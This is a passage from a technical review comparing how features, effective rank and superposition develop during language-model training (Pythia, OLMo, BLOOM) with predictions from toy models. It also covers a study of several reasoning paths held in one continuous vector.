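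In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked when features become important for grammar. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on groups of three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000.

Researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct answer at each checkpoint. At 1 billion tokens, important features included one for the word ending "-ists". At 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that describe people. A feature can also lose importance and regain it. A feature that detects the noun "woman" had 55% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. These estimates measure a feature's effect on one task, not how much its direction overlaps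 with those of other features.

A model can represent something before its outputs show it, because the output layer also has to learn. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the last layer's activations almost perfectly by step 512, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Estimates of when features form can therefore be too late if they are based on accuracy or loss.

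The output layer reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models studied. A test on Pythia-160M measured whether the vectors for individual tokens separated 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. The median accuracy rose from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.87 at the end, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B had a similar peak in reorganisation 1–3% of the way through training, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

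Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, close to most of these changes, so He and colleagues tested whether the learning-rate schedule sets their timing. In small models with 31 million parameters, the typical output-layer feature peaked at step 64, and halving the warm-up period did not change this. Quadrupling the output layer's learning rate moved the peak to step 32, and dividing it by four moved the peak to step 128. Each setting had only one training run. The experiment covered only the output layer, so what sets the timing in the middle layers is still unknown.

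### How many dimensions do the activations use?

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of a layer's activations. It used the formula that Bereska and colleagues used for the effective number of features, but with q_i as the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. In the Pythia and OLMo models, the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later shrank. The models' predictions best matched the frequencies of short word sequences towards the end of the growth phase. Performance on questions that need longer context kept improving while the effective rank later shrank.

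Other work supports parts of this sequence. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that activations in the last layers of four Pythia models became very similar to one another early in training, and saw the same pattern in OLMo-2-7B. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used a different measure of dimension and found a sharp drop, a recovery and a late decrease in Pythia-1.4B. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reported an expansion and contraction in separately trained models, though at different times in different layers.

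The linear stage of the toy model can produce the first collapse and recovery. Suppose two features have variances 1 and 1/4, and each has a perpendicular direction of starting length 0.01. The effective rank of the hidden activations starts at 1.65. The first feature grows four times as fast, so when it is close to full length, the second has hardly grown and the effective rank is about 1.0. The effective rank returns to 1.65 once the second feature catches up. This example does not reproduce the later contraction. Li and colleagues, using their own simple models, also link their phases to unequal token frequencies and a narrow layer.

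Effective rank does not measure overlap between features. Thirty equally active features on perpendicular directions have an effective rank of 30, and so do sixty arranged in antipodal pairs. Effective rank also gives little weight to directions with low variance, which may still matter. On science questions, Pythia-1B scored 0.84 with all its directions, 0.85 without the ten with the highest variance, and 0.23 with only those ten.

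### Overlap at the end of training

Liu and colleagues, who used weight decay to control superposition in the toy model, also measured overlap in the output layers of trained language models. They treated every token as a feature and its row of output weights as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m across models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

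These layers clearly have more token directions than dimensions, but the average is little help in working out how training arranged them. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the smallest possible average is 0.00128 and random directions give 0.00130, so an untrained output layer with random weights would pass the same test. The average can also hide groups of related words, and the category tests on Pythia-160M show that such groups do form. Liu and colleagues left the question of how the angles change during training to future work.

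There are two possible explanations for why language models reach strong superposition without special pressure on vector lengths. The first is that a language model's loss penalises probability given to the wrong token. Even a rare token's vector can reduce this penalty by pointing away from others, which a vector of length zero can't do. The second is that there may be enough room for all the tokens, since the limit of about m²/2 equally overlapping directions is some 295,000 at m = 768, well above the size of the vocabulary. Neither explanation has been tested experimentally in language models yet.

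### Several search paths in one vector

*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses the word superposition in a different sense, to mean that one vector holds several possible next steps in the model's reasoning. Its models reason by feeding an output vector back in as the next input, without first converting it to a token, which would commit the model to one step. Their task is to follow arrows through a network of nodes and decide which of two destinations is reachable from a starting node.

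Their theory covers a simplified transformer with two layers. It assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy the two ends of each arrow to one position, and that the nodes' vectors E(v) are perpendicular. After c steps, the model's "thought" is the sum of the vectors of the K nodes reachable within c steps, divided by √K. The second layer attends to arrows that start at one of these nodes and adds the vectors of the nodes they lead to.

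The strength of this attention is a number μ, called the index-matching logit. A logit is a score that a model normally converts into a probability, but the simplified attention here uses the score directly. The next thought contains exactly the nodes reachable within c + 1 steps if μ is positive, and gains no new nodes if μ is 0.

In the thought-generation stage of training, the model sees one correct path for each network and is rewarded only for predicting the next node on that path. Let k_v be the number of arrows that lead to node v from nodes already reached, and k* the value for the correct next node. Gradient descent gives

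dμ/dt ∝ k* − F(μ)

where F(μ) is the average of k_v, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each node. A larger μ favours nodes with many incoming arrows, so F rises with μ towards the largest k_v. If k* is below this maximum, μ stops growing at the finite value where F(μ) = k*. If k* equals the maximum, μ grows without limit.

For example, suppose a network has 20 nodes. The model has reached the starting node and its three neighbours, each by one arrow. Two arrows lead from these nodes to a new node A, and one leads to a new node B, which is on the correct path. Solving F(μ) = 1 gives μ = 2.75. At this value, A is about four times as likely as B, so the model still gives B a reasonable weight. At twice this μ, A would be about 16 times as likely. The bound therefore keeps the model from putting too much weight on a node just because many arrows lead to it.

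Surprisingly, μ stays bounded because the model is trained on a single path. If the loss instead rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, μ grows without limit.

In the prediction stage, the model learns to combine two signals. One raises the score of every node in the final thought, and the other raises the scores of the two possible destinations. Only the reachable destination receives both. In the theory, the two signals grow without limit in a fixed ratio, and the probability of the correct answer approaches 1.

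Zhu and colleagues tested this with a two-layer GPT-2-style model, which reached 96.2% accuracy. They tracked how much more strongly the model attended to arrows from newly reached nodes than to other arrows. This difference levelled off at about 60 after 125 passes through the data, as predicted. When the loss rewarded all reachable nodes, the difference kept rising. The two signals in the prediction stage also levelled off, contrary to the theory. This may be because the thoughts keep changing in real training but are fixed in the theory.

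This vector combines several reasoning paths, rather than packing in more features than it has dimensions. It holds several nodes because several are active at once. The nodes' vectors are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other, and there are at least as many dimensions as nodes. Overlap works in the toy model because few features are active at once. If the nodes' vectors overlapped, keeping many paths open would increase the interference.

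### How language models compare with the toy models

| Result in toy models | Language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network is linear at first | Not tested | Models learn simple token statistics first, but no test of linearity |
| Features appear in jumps | Seen for some features | Other features form gradually |
| Features exchange dimensionality in jumps | Not tested | Only the total over all features |
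| Common features come first | Seen for token statistics, not tested for features in general | Token and token-pair frequencies come before most new features |
| Features overlap from early on | Seen for tokens | Far more token vectors than dimensions from the start |
| Features first take separate dimensions and share them later | Not seen | Total dimensionality falls early in training |

The early learning of token pairs resembles a linear stage, because a model can compute the scores for the next token by multiplying the current token's vector by the output weights. But a network with active nonlinear layers could learn the same statistics. A more direct test would compare the model's outputs early in training with those of its best linear approximation.

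The evidence on jumps depends on how often researchers saved the weights. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and Ge and colleagues used only 12 of the checkpoints after step 10,000. A feature that appears within ten steps would look the same as one that takes several hundred. Many features begin to form at about the same time. This would fit parallel learning, but the features could also all depend on the same earlier change in the network.

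It should be easier to test whether a model learns common features first. A crosscoder already shows how often each feature is active and when its direction grows, so researchers could compare the two. They would need to account for the crosscoder's bias, since it has more examples of common features to learn from and may detect them earlier for that reason alone.

A language model's token vectors are random at the start of training but already distinguishable, unlike the toy model's tiny starting vectors. Later layers can therefore learn to use the token vectors before training has arranged their directions.
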